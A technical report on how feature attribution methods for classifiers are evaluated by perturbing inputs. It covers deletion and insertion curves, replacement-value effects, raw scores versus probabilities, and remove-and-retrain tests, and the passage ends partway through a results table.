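# Scoring feature attributions by perturbing important and unimportant inputs

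## Feature attributions and why they are tested by changing the input

A feature attribution is a set of numbers, one for each input to a machine-learning model, meant to show how much that input mattered to a particular output. The inputs may be pixels, words or the entries on a loan application. A clinician may use the numbers to check that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may use them to find the spurious feature behind a mistake. Creditors in the United States who refuse a loan must give the applicant their principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that researchers have proposed algorithmic explanation methods for writing the notices that give these reasons. All these uses require the attribution to be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what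 the model does with the input, whether or not it looks convincing.

Most of the models at issue are classifiers. A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes a score for each of K classes. Its decision is the class with the highest score. Many networks also convert the raw scores into probabilities that sum to one, so the probability of a class can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used raw scores for this reason when generating images typical of a class. Changing the input can also change the probabilities without changing the decision. For example, if the probability of "robin" drops from 0.95 to 0.60, the decision is still "robin".

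An attribution for an image gives each pixel a score, and overlaying the scores on the image produces a saliency map. To test an attribution, evaluators usually sort the features by score, put the top K in the relevant set S_r, and put the rest in the irrelevant set S̄_r. Here K is the number of features in S_r, not the number of classes. In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) let the user choose K, though in their own experiments they vary it and plot the results as a curve. Sorting keeps the order of the scores but discards their sizes, so scores of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 give the same sets, for every K, as scores of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04.

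### The main families of attribution method

The gradient method measures how fast a class score changes when a feature changes slightly. In a linear model, these rates are the weights. For a deep network, Simonyan and colleagues approximated the score near the given image with a linear function and used its weights, which a single backward pass computes. A small change to a pixel with a large weight affects the score a lot. But a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives no credit to x, even though it is the function's only input.

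Their remedy, integrated gradients, accumulates the gradients along a straight line from a reference input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the one-variable example, with x′ = 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average slope is therefore ½, and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

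*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from the model's expected output when no features are known, reveals the features one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change in the expected output. The credit depends on the order in which the features are revealed, so SHAP averages over all orders. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, beyond which SHAP values have to be approximated, usually by sampling.

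Leave-one-out is a cruder method that blanks out a single feature or patch, records how far the model's score falls, and restores the input before moving to the next. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) uses an early version for images, covering one patch at a time to find which parts of a scene matter to the classifier. The method can miss redundant features, because the model can still use one when the other is removed.

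Learned masks can perturb whole regions at once. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) gave every pixel a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much a blur, a constant colour or noise replaces it. They then used gradient descent to find a mask that lowers the class score as much as possible while deleting as little of the image as possible. They called this the deletion game. In the preservation game, they looked for the smallest region that keeps the score high.

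These methods compute different quantities, so they can disagree even when each is applied correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller of the two along the entire line from the reference to the input. Shapley methods, which average over orders, give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective. Changing the reference can also change the attributions that a single method produces. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the product x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where integrated gradients splits the credit equally if the reference is (0, 0) but gives it all to x₂ if the reference is (1, 0). Methods also disagree on more than toy functions. Sarpong and Commey's survey cites work by Krishna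 and colleagues, who applied six methods to the same predictions on four tasks. The median rank correlation between the explanations was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orderings.

### Why a plausible map may be wrong

We usually can't settle such disagreements by comparing each attribution with the truth, because for a trained network the truth is usually unknown. Nobody specified which pixels the network should rely on, and inspecting its millions of parameters doesn't show which ones it does rely on. The min example also shows that the question "how much did this feature matter?" has no single answer until someone chooses what to compare the input with.

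One substitute is human judgement, which can be applied by drawing a box around the object and measuring how much of the attribution falls inside it. But the box records where people think the evidence is, which may not be what the network used. Sundararajan and colleagues describe an image of a cabbage butterfly for which integrated gradients also picked out pixels on the leaf. The box test penalises those pixels whether or not the network used the leaf as context, so it cannot distinguish a correct attribution from a faulty method. Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because no empirical evaluation they could think of separated a misbehaving attribution method from a misbehaving model or from artefacts of altering the data, a concern that also applies to perturbation tests.

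Judging a map by eye is even less reliable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and recomputed the maps at each step. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change substantially, and gradient maps did. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, showed no change however many layers were randomized. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the rank correlation between the signed scores and the original ones dropped to zero almost immediately. An edge detector, which has no access to the model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps, so a bird-shaped map may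 reflect the photograph more than the network.

### Two expectations, and what they demand

A breast MRI case study, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), defines a faithful attribution map as one that identifies every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Perturbation tests check this by changing some of the inputs, running the model again and observing the output. If the attribution is good, disturbing the features it ranks as important should change the decision, and disturbing the unimportant ones should not. The deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore features in order of rank, rely on both expectations. So do the adversarial tests of Hsieh and colleagues, although they assume only that changes to the remaining features have a "weaker influence" on the prediction when the important ones are held fixed, rather than no influence.

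The two expectations correspond to necessity and sufficiency. A is necessary for B if B cannot hold without A, and sufficient if A guarantees B. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) gives the examples that air is necessary for human life and that being a mammal is sufficient for having a spine. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a robin on a branch "robin", and an attribution marks the bird as important. The bird is necessary if painting over it changes the label, and sufficient if the label stays the same however the branch and sky are changed.

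Sufficiency and necessity may well go together when the picture contains one robin, but with two robins a map can have one property without the other. A map that marks only the left-hand bird is sufficient, because that bird alone can produce the label, but it is not necessary, because the other bird can produce it too. If the classifier recognises neither a headless robin nor a head on its own, a map that marks both heads is necessary but insufficient. A sufficiency test scores the first map higher, while a necessity test scores the second higher. Shanklin and colleagues prove that two established scores of this kind can rank maps in opposite orders, so the choice between them depends partly on what one wants an explanation to do.

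*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) formally defines sufficiency and necessity for models with a numerical output. Let f_S(x) be the average output when the features in a set S keep their values and the others are drawn at random from a reference distribution. Let f_∅ be the average output when all features are drawn from that distribution.

- S is ε-sufficient if f_S(x) lies within ε of the original output f(x).
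- S is ε-necessary if randomising S alone brings the average output within ε of f_∅.

A changed label isn't enough to establish this kind of necessity, because covering part of the robin might turn "robin" into "thrush" while leaving the output far from uninformative.

A sufficient set can fail to be necessary when important features lie outside it, as with the second bird. But suppose that S stays ε-sufficient whatever features are added to it, and that T is ε-necessary. If S and T shared no features, randomising T would leave S intact, so the average output would stay within ε of f(x). Because T is ε-necessary, the same average would also be within ε of f_∅, so f(x) and f_∅ would be at most 2ε apart. S and T must therefore overlap whenever the input's effect on the output, measured as the distance between f(x) and f_∅, is greater than 2ε.

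Another approach tests features one at a time. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) proposes measuring a feature's necessity by letting a search change only that feature and counting how often the decision flips. For sufficiency, the search instead holds that feature fixed and changes the others.

The features an attribution ranks highest are not necessarily a sufficient set. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) compares SHAP's top one to nine features with those chosen by a method designed around sufficiency, using credit and spam data. The sufficiency-based method did better at every set size. That is expected, since the comparison tested what the method was designed for, but the result is still a reason to check that an attribution's top features are sufficient before treating them as such.

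The expectation about unimportant features is less reliable than the one about important features, because it can fail even when the attribution is accurate. "Irrelevant" means only that a feature fell outside the top K. If 1,000 features contribute almost equally to a model's decision and an attribution reports exactly that, the top 100 hold about a tenth of the credit and the "irrelevant" 900 hold the rest. Disturbing those 900 may well flip the decision, and a test that relies on the expectation would then give an accurate attribution a low score. The milder wording of Hsieh and colleagues does not avoid this problem, since the 900 together outweigh the 100. How often trained networks resemble this case is an empirical question.

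### Two meanings of robustness

"Robustness" has two easily confused meanings in this literature. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation method as robust if its explanations stay the same, or nearly the same, under slight changes to the input, the model or the method's own settings. Other authors call much the same thing sensitivity or stability. One formal version, which Sarpong and Commey list among their axioms, requires a constant L such that ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖ ≤ L‖x₁ − x₂‖ for every pair of inputs, where φ(x) is the attribution at x. They add that raw gradient maps do not satisfy this condition in practice. In this report, robustness in this sense is called explanation stability.

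The other meaning concerns the decision. Hsieh and colleagues introduced Robustness-S, the size of the smallest change that flips the decision when only the features in a chosen set S can change. Under their two assumptions, this number should be small for the features a good attribution marks as relevant and large for those it marks as irrelevant.

According to Mishra and colleagues, studies of stability under input changes pick changes that leave the prediction the same or nearly so, and then check how much the explanation changes. Measuring Robustness-S instead means holding the explanation fixed and looking for the change that overturns the decision. An explanation can be stable even where the decision is easy to overturn. For example, a linear classifier has the same gradient at every input, as Fong and Vedaldi point out when they object to reading gradients as saliency, so its gradient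 explanation is perfectly stable. Yet a tiny change will flip the classification of an input that is just beside the boundary between two classes. Stability results therefore cannot replace measurements of Robustness-S, and only the latter test whether the decision depends on the features an attribution ranks highly.

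## Removing pixels: deletion, insertion and the replacement value

Perturbation tests that erase features differ in the order in which they erase them, the value they substitute and the output they record. Any of these choices can change which attribution method scores best.

### Pixel flipping and region perturbation

Handwritten digits are the easiest case because a pixel in a black-and-white digit has only two values, so erasing it can mean switching it to the other one. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015) uses pixel flipping to test layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the classifier's output back through the network and divides it among the inputs while keeping the total the same. Negative LRP scores mark pixels that count against a class. One experiment took images of a 3, computed the scores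 for the class 8, and flipped the most negative pixels first. The prediction of 3 declined sharply, and at some intermediate percentages of flips the classifier identified the digit as an 8. The result was less clean when 4s were flipped towards 9. The digit turned into a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the prediction of 9 rose only moderately.

A pixel in a colour photograph has no opposite value to flip to. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, therefore replaced the flip with any operation g that removes the information at a given location. The attribution sorts the locations into a sequence r₁, r₂, …, r_L, most relevant first, and the test alters them one after another:

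x⁽⁰⁾ = x,  x⁽ᵏ⁾ = g(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, r_k)

After each step the test records the model's score f for the predicted class. The summary figure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), where the angle brackets stand for an average over images:

AOPC = 1/(L+1) × ⟨ Σ_{k=0}^{L} [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩

This is just the average drop in the score, so a larger AOPC means a better ranking.

In the experiments, each location was a block of 9 × 9 pixels, which g filled with random values from a uniform distribution. Samek and colleagues chose random filling because they count a region as highly relevant if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowers the score, and because they didn't want the result to depend on one specialised way of removing information. They replaced the first 100 blocks, or 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. They did this for 5,040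 images from each of three collections.

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets. The gradient method had the lowest, and on the scene dataset SUN397 it scored below a random ordering of the blocks. Samek and colleagues point out that a gradient describes a change in one specific direction, while random filling can change the pixels in any direction. The classifier was also trained on a different photograph dataset, so its gradients on SUN397 may have been less meaningful.

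The gap between the attribution methods and random ordering was much smaller on the two scene collections than on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs. Samek and colleagues attribute this to cluttered scenes containing evidence almost everywhere. A low AOPC can therefore come from a poor map or from an image whose evidence is spread out, and comparing the map with a random ordering of the same image helps to distinguish these cases. The test also stops after perturbing 15.7% of the image, so the order of the remaining 84.3% doesn't affect AOPC.

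### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave the deletion and insertion tests their usual form. Their deletion test runs as follows:

1. Record the model's probability for the class on the original image.
2. Set the next N pixels in the ranking to zero and record the probability again.
3. Repeat until every pixel is zero.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

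A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. Here a large area is good because it means a few highly ranked pixels were enough to bring the probability back.

Suppose an image has five regions and a model gives "robin" a probability of 0.90. Removing the regions in the order of one attribution might reduce the probability to 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0. If straight lines join the points, the area under this deletion curve is 0.184. The reverse order might give 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 and 0, with an area of 0.716. The average drops, calculated as in AOPC, are 0.67 for the first order and 0.23 for the reverse. When every region is removed and the fill is constant, all orderings for an image start at the same probability and end at the same probability,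 so the deletion area and the average drop always rank them the same way. In practice the two tests can rank orderings differently because they use different fills, stop at different points or record different outputs.

Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred image in the insertion test and set pixels to a constant value in the deletion test. Restoring pixels onto a plain canvas can create false evidence. If the restored patch is oval, for example, the classifier may report a balloon. A blurred canvas avoids sharp edges around the patch, and it gave higher insertion scores for every attribution method. Blurring small regions didn't work for deletion, because a good classifier can infer the missing detail from the surroundings and from what remains after the blur. They chose both fills based on how the classifier reacts to them, without settling what it means for a pixel to be absent.

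The RISE paper compares its own method with three others on ImageNet. RISE runs the classifier on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that keep the class probability high. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's output on altered copies of the image. The sliding-window method covers one square of the image at a time, and Grad-CAM combines a network's internal feature maps using gradients.

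| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.727 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.101 | 0.694 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.109 | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.116 | 0.662 | 0.592 |

RISE came first in every column. The deletion test may favour it, because RISE builds its maps by dimming pixels to zero and the test removes pixels the same way. But RISE also came first on insertion, where the missing pixels are blurred rather than set to zero.

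Insertion scores are better for ResNet50, but all four methods have better (lower) deletion scores with VGG16. Petsiuk and colleagues remark that the values are better for ResNet50, the better classifier, which is true only of insertion. A network whose prediction persists when much of the image is missing tends to have a larger area under both curves, which improves its insertion score and worsens its deletion score. The scores can be used to compare two maps for the same network, but a difference between networks may have little to do with the maps.

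### The same tests for text

Evaluations of text classifiers often use a pair of scores called comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Let r be the set of words an attribution picks out, and let f be the probability of the predicted class:

- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)
- sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because removing the chosen words should lower the predicted class's probability. Sufficiency measures how much probability is lost when only the chosen words remain, so a low score is good, despite the name.

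Suppose a model gives the review "the plot was dull but the acting was superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive. If removing "superb" lowers this to 0.20, the word's comprehensiveness is 0.70. If "superb" alone gets 0.95, its sufficiency is −0.05 (lower is better). To score a whole ranking, an evaluator can compute both numbers for several sizes of the top-ranked set and average each one across sizes, much as the area under a curve does for images.

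With text, an evaluator can delete a word and close the gap without choosing a replacement value, but what remains may be an ungrammatical fragment unlike anything in the training data. Overwriting the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, keeps the length fixed but requires a replacement value.

### Which end of the ranking to remove first

Pixel removal can also start with the least relevant features. A good map should then allow the test to remove a lot before the prediction suffers. This is closely related to insertion. Hsieh and colleagues write the two scores for an input x, a reference x′ and a set of important features S as

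DEL(x, x′, S) = f(x′_S ; x_S̄)  and  INSR(x, x′, S) = f(x_S ; x′_S̄)

where S̄ is the set of all other features. Deletion gives the features in S their reference values and leaves the others alone, while insertion does the reverse. It follows that INSR(x, x′, S) = DEL(x, x′, S̄). If both tests use the same reference, removing features from the bottom of the ranking until K are left produces exactly the same input as inserting the top K. The curve for removing the least relevant first is then the insertion curve read backwards, with the same area. In terms of what the tests measure, removing the most relevant first tests necessity, and removing the least relevant first tests sufficiency.

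Starting with the least relevant features also has a practical advantage. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, notes that removing pixels creates patterns with high spatial frequencies (abrupt changes from one pixel to the next), which tend to destroy a network's performance wherever they fall. This damage counts in the map's favour if the test removes the most relevant pixels first, but against it if the test starts with the least relevant.

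SHAP's ImageNet results in Hsieh and colleagues' experiments may be an example. When uniform noise replaced the pixels, SHAP had the best deletion score of nine methods, 143.27, against 219.52 for the runner-up. Its insertion score was 28.06, slightly worse than the 31.73 of a random ordering. Hsieh and colleagues found SHAP's maps rather noisy and suspected that the deletion score came from features that are easy to disrupt but not meaningful.

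Grabska-Barwińska proposed a test that keeps removing pixels until the decision flips and then measures how much of the image had to go. If x_s is the image at that point, the score is

e(x, s) = 1 − ‖x_s‖₂ / ‖x‖₂

where ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values. For an image with two pixels of values 3 and 4, the norm is 5. Blanking the first leaves a norm of 4 and gives e = 0.2, while blanking the second gives e = 0.4. When the least relevant pixels go first, a higher e is better. When the most relevant go first, a lower e is better.

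On VGG-16, removing the most relevant pixels first flipped the decision after about 4% of the signal was gone, whichever saliency map set the order, so the test hardly separated good maps from bad ones. Removing the least relevant pixels first flipped the decision only after between 20% and 40% was gone, and the methods differed clearly.

To separate the effect of a map's content from that of its texture, Grabska-Barwińska added a control. She repeated the removal using a map that the same method had produced for a different image, and subtracted the result:

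δe = e(x, s) − e(x, ξ)

Here ξ is the borrowed map, which has similar spatial frequencies and pixel values but was made for a different image. The control is needed because smooth maps disturb the network less than fine-grained ones, even when they come from the wrong image. With the control, the two directions largely agreed about which methods were better, though starting from the least relevant pixels still gave an effect about twice as large. For a map that averaged the internal layers of VGG-16, the correct map allowed 15% more signal to be removed than a borrowed one when the least relevant pixels were removed first, and required 8% less to be removed when the most relevant were removed first. In ResNet-50, starting from the least relevant pixels, a map from the top layer allowed about 10% more signal to be removed than a borrowed map, and a gradient map only about 2% more.

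The control may be too strict for some images. Photographs often show their subject near the centre, so a borrowed map can overlap with the right object by chance, which would make the correct map look less informative than it is. The measure itself also has a weakness, since blanking a dark pixel removes almost no signal whether or not the network relies on it.

### When a pixel already has the replacement value

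A dark pixel poses a more serious problem when the replacement is black, because blanking it changes nothing. Theorem A.4 of Hsieh and colleagues makes this exact. If x_i = x′_i and feature i is not yet in S, then

DEL(x, x′, S ∪ {i}) = DEL(x, x′, S)  and  INSR(x, x′, S ∪ {i}) = INSR(x, x′, S)

In the first equation, the model's inputs on the two sides can differ only at feature i, which has the value x′_i on the left and x_i on the right. These values are equal by assumption, so the inputs are identical and the model gives the same output for both. The same reasoning proves the second equation, where feature i has the value x_i on the left and x′_i on the right.

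The theorem holds however much the model relies on feature i. A good map should lower the deletion score and raise the insertion score as early as possible, so ranking feature i near the top wastes a position that another feature could have used. A map can improve its score by ranking feature i last. With a black reference, for instance, marking the dog in a photograph of a black dog does not improve the map's score.

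Changing only the reference value can reverse which of two pixel rankings scores better, even for the same model and input. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₂(1 − x₁), and let the input be (0, 1), so that f = 1. This could be part of a digit classifier that requires both a white stroke at x₂ and an empty space at x₁. If the reference is 0, removing x₂ takes the output to 0, while removing x₁ does nothing. The order x₂, x₁ gets a deletion area of 0.25, and the order x₁, x₂ gets 0.75. If the reference is 1, x₂ already has the reference value, so removing it does nothing, while removing x₁ takes the output to 0. The two areas are therefore swapped.

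Many attribution methods have the same bias. The formula for integrated gradients multiplies by x_i − x′_i, so a feature that equals its reference gets a score of zero. Hsieh and colleagues prove that LRP, the related DeepLIFT method and the Shapley value with a single reference also give such a feature a score of zero. A test that uses the same reference as the method can't reveal this fault in the map, because it ignores the same features.

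To see how much the reference matters in practice, Hsieh and colleagues repeated the tests with several replacement values on MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on black backgrounds. Black is 0 and white is 1. They removed or inserted between 5% and 45% of the pixels and averaged over 100 images. Methods that need a reference of their own used 0, apart from expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many references. The counterfactual method looks for a small change to the input that would alter the decision. Greedy-AS, which Hsieh and colleagues designed, selects features step by step to optimise Robustness-S. These are the areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

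| Method | Reference 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 66.36 | 115.88 | 271.11 | 481.67 | 647.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 134.64 | 133.06 | 258.50 | 305.38 | 372.18 |
| Expected gradients | 138.57 | 161.28 | 195.47 | 250.57 | 310.50 |
| Counterfactual | 840.78 | 354.05 | 90.50 | 89.38 | 101.31 |
| Greedy-AS | 252.44 | 90.89 | 155.59 | 176.85 | 223.99 |
| Random order | 453.01 | 426.21 | 392.69 | 451.18 | 495.91 |

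SHAP is the best method at reference 0 and worse than a random order at reference 1. Its insertion score falls from 656.55 to 89.83, where random ordering gets 81.44. The theorem suggests that this happens because the black background gets no credit when the reference is 0, so SHAP's top pixels lie on the white strokes. Most of those pixels hardly change when the test replaces them with white. A random order does better because it turns some of the background white. The counterfactual method goes from the worst deletion score at reference 0 to the best at 0.5 and above, as expected if it marks empty spaces where an added stroke would change the digit.

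Hsieh and colleagues conclude that Greedy-AS performs stably among the top methods because it assumes no reference. This fits most of their results, but at reference 0 Greedy-AS came sixth of nine on deletion, behind even the plain gradient. The theorem is relevant to this result because Greedy-AS can pick out important black pixels, which get no credit in a test with a black reference.

Scores also depend on the replacement value when the input is text. Hsieh and colleagues had each method choose five keywords from questions in Yahoo! Answers, and replaced word embeddings with either zeros or random vectors. With zeros, SHAP had the best insertion score, 8.63, while a random choice of words scored 0.34. With random vectors, SHAP scored 0.07, lower than the random choice, which scored 0.10.

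Other replacement values have the same problem with different features. Blurring barely alters a region that is already smooth, and filling with the mean colour barely alters features close to the mean. Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the population mean, samples from the training data and blurred copies among the common choices for attribution methods, and argue that no such method is free of assumptions. The same is true of tests that replace features, so a deletion score means little unless the evaluator states the replacement value. Testing with several values, as Hsieh and colleagues did, at least shows whether a method's lead over others depends on one of them.

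### Raw scores or probabilities

A further choice is which output to record. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, argue against raw class scores, also called logits. The softmax function is the usual way of turning raw scores f₁(x), …, f_C(x) into probabilities:

p(y = i | x) = exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

Adding the same function g(x) to every raw score multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities for every possible image while their raw scores respond differently to the removal of a pixel. Suppose removing a patch takes the scores for "robin" and "thrush" from 5 and 1 to 3 and −1. The drop of 2 in the robin score would count as an effect of the patch in a test on raw scores, even though the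 probability of "robin" stays at 0.982.

Srinivas and Fleuret also show what the drop in a raw score does measure. One can read the scores as defining a joint probability density over images and classes,

p(x, y = i) = exp(f_i(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total equal one. Applying Bayes' rule to this density gives back the softmax probabilities, so the density fits the classifier's predictions exactly. If all C classes are equally likely, the density of images within class i is p(x | y = i) = C × exp(f_i(x)) / Z. For a perturbation v, the constants cancel:

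log [p(x + v | y = i) / p(x | y = i)] = f_i(x + v) − f_i(x)

A perturbation test on raw scores records exactly the right-hand side. It therefore measures how plausible the altered picture is as a robin, compared with the original, under the network's implicit model of robin pictures. It doesn't measure whether the network can still tell a robin from a thrush. Srinivas and Fleuret advise recording the change in probabilities or classification accuracy instead.

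The argument from adding g(x) doesn't depend on the implicit density. Nobody trained the network to model the density of images, so that density may describe real robins poorly, but this would only make raw scores harder to interpret. The advice applies to published results, and Srinivas and Fleuret name the work of Samek and colleagues as a case where the test used raw scores. The MNIST areas above also seem to come from something other than probabilities. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if the output never exceeded 1, a curve that ends at 45% of them could enclose an area of at most about 353. Several of the areas are far larger.

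But probabilities change very little when the model is confident. If the robin score falls from 20 to 10 while the thrush score stays at 5, the robin's lead shrinks from 15 to 5, but its probability only falls from almost exactly 1 to 0.993. An evaluator could record the lead instead, since subtracting one raw score from another also cancels g(x). The test that removes signal until the decision flips is also unaffected by g(x), because adding the same amount to every score never changes which class has the highest score.

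## Keeping altered inputs familiar to the model

A photograph with a third of its pixels painted grey is unlike anything in an ordinary training set, a mismatch usually called distribution shift. If the score for "robin" falls when an evaluator removes the top-ranked pixels, the network may have lost the evidence it relied on, or the score may have fallen only because the altered image is unfamiliar. In the second case, removing almost any pixels would have lowered the score, so the drop reveals little about the attribution.

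Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it because it had not been trained on such images.

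He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, ran a detector of unfamiliar inputs on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It flagged 10.15% of the original test images, 64.24% of the images without their top-ranked tenth of pixels, and 99.99% of those with only that tenth on a black background. The paper also found that removing random features often lowers the score more than removing the features an attribution ranks highest. In one example, removing 20% of the words in a piece of code at random cut a model's confidence that the code was vulnerable from about 100% to about 12%. Removing the 20% that the gradient method or integrated gradients ranked highest cut it only to about 28%.

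An evaluator can train the network on inputs with parts removed, or fill the gaps so that they are harder to detect. Another option is to make small adversarial changes instead of removing anything.

### Remove and retrain

The test that Hooker and colleagues designed, remove and retrain (ROAR), takes the first route:

1. Compute the attribution for every training and test image, using the trained network.
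2. In every image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the mean colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered training set.
4. Measure their accuracy on the matching altered test set, averaged over five training runs.

A good attribution should make accuracy fall quickly, because even a network that is used to gaps can't recover information that is gone.

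On ImageNet and two other photograph collections, the gradient method, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ordering at every level of removal. They also did no better than an edge filter that ignores the model. These methods had appeared to work when the model wasn't retrained. SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions for 15 noisy copies of an image, didn't help. Two variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the attributions before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

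Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained 2,700 networks, five on each of 540 altered datasets. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports ROAR results only for CIFAR-10, because comparing eight methods at five levels with three repetitions (120 training runs) would have taken too much computation on ImageNet.

ROAR also measures the accuracy of networks other than the one the attribution describes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the inputs may have been uninformative, or other inputs may contain the same information.

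Their own artificial example shows why the change of model matters. Each data point has 16 features,

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

and the label depends on whether z is positive. The vector a is zero except in its first four entries, so only four features contain z. Hooker and colleagues deliberately ranked the other 12 first. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly as these 12 disappeared. With retraining it held until they were all gone, which Hooker and colleagues count as a success for ROAR.

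The 12 features contain the noise η, which also contaminates the four informative ones. A least-squares model can use the 12 features to estimate the noise and subtract it, so in general it gives them nonzero weights, and removing them makes its predictions worse. A retrained model can instead cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another. ROAR correctly indicates that the task doesn't require the 12 features, but an attribution that credited them would have been faithful to the original model.

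### The hidden assumption and the sign issue

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, a paper in the AAAI 2026 proceedings, turn this gap between task and model into a general criticism. Let N be the set of all features, S the top-ranked ones and y the label. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. ROAR expects a good attribution to achieve

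Ĩ(N \ S; y) ≈ 0

where the tilde refers to the altered dataset. In other words, the remaining features should tell a new network nothing about the label. An attribution can only achieve this by marking every feature that is useful for the task, including those the original network ignored. If that network recognised a robin by its beak alone, a faithful map would mark the beak, and the retrained network would learn to use the feathers.

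Cai and colleagues also identify a "sign issue". ROAR removes the features with the most positive scores first and those with negative scores last, even though features that count against the predicted class may be highly relevant. Suppose handwritten 7s and 1s share a stroke. ROAR removes the stroke from the 1s, where it has a positive score, but keeps it in the 7s, where it counts as evidence for 1 and so has a negative score. Only the 7s then have the stroke, so a retrained network can identify a 7 from the stroke alone.

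Cai and colleagues prove a general version, in which removal increases the mutual information between such shared features and the class. Their proof assumes that removal erases the shared features from every image of the other class and from no image of this class. Real attributions will only approximate this condition.

Negative scores can even fall on features that support the class. If a patch raises the raw score for "robin" by 1 and the raw score for "thrush" by 3, it can still lower the probability of "robin". Negative pixels on the bird therefore don't prove that the map is bad.

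One fix is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores before removing them. Another is to keep the top-ranked features, remove the rest and retrain, which Cai and colleagues call KEAR. This tests whether the top-ranked features are sufficient instead of whether they are necessary, so an attribution can score well without identifying every useful feature. To reduce computation, they propose KAFT-C, which retrains only the original network's final layer, using a tenth of the data for a tenth of the epochs. They report that it is 100 times faster than KEAR. The retrained network also stays closer to the one being explained, because the earlier layers are unchanged.

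The table gives percentage accuracies with 90% of the features removed. Lower is better for ROAR, and higher is better for KEAR and KAFT-C. STL-10 is another collection of photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset and test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ROAR | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
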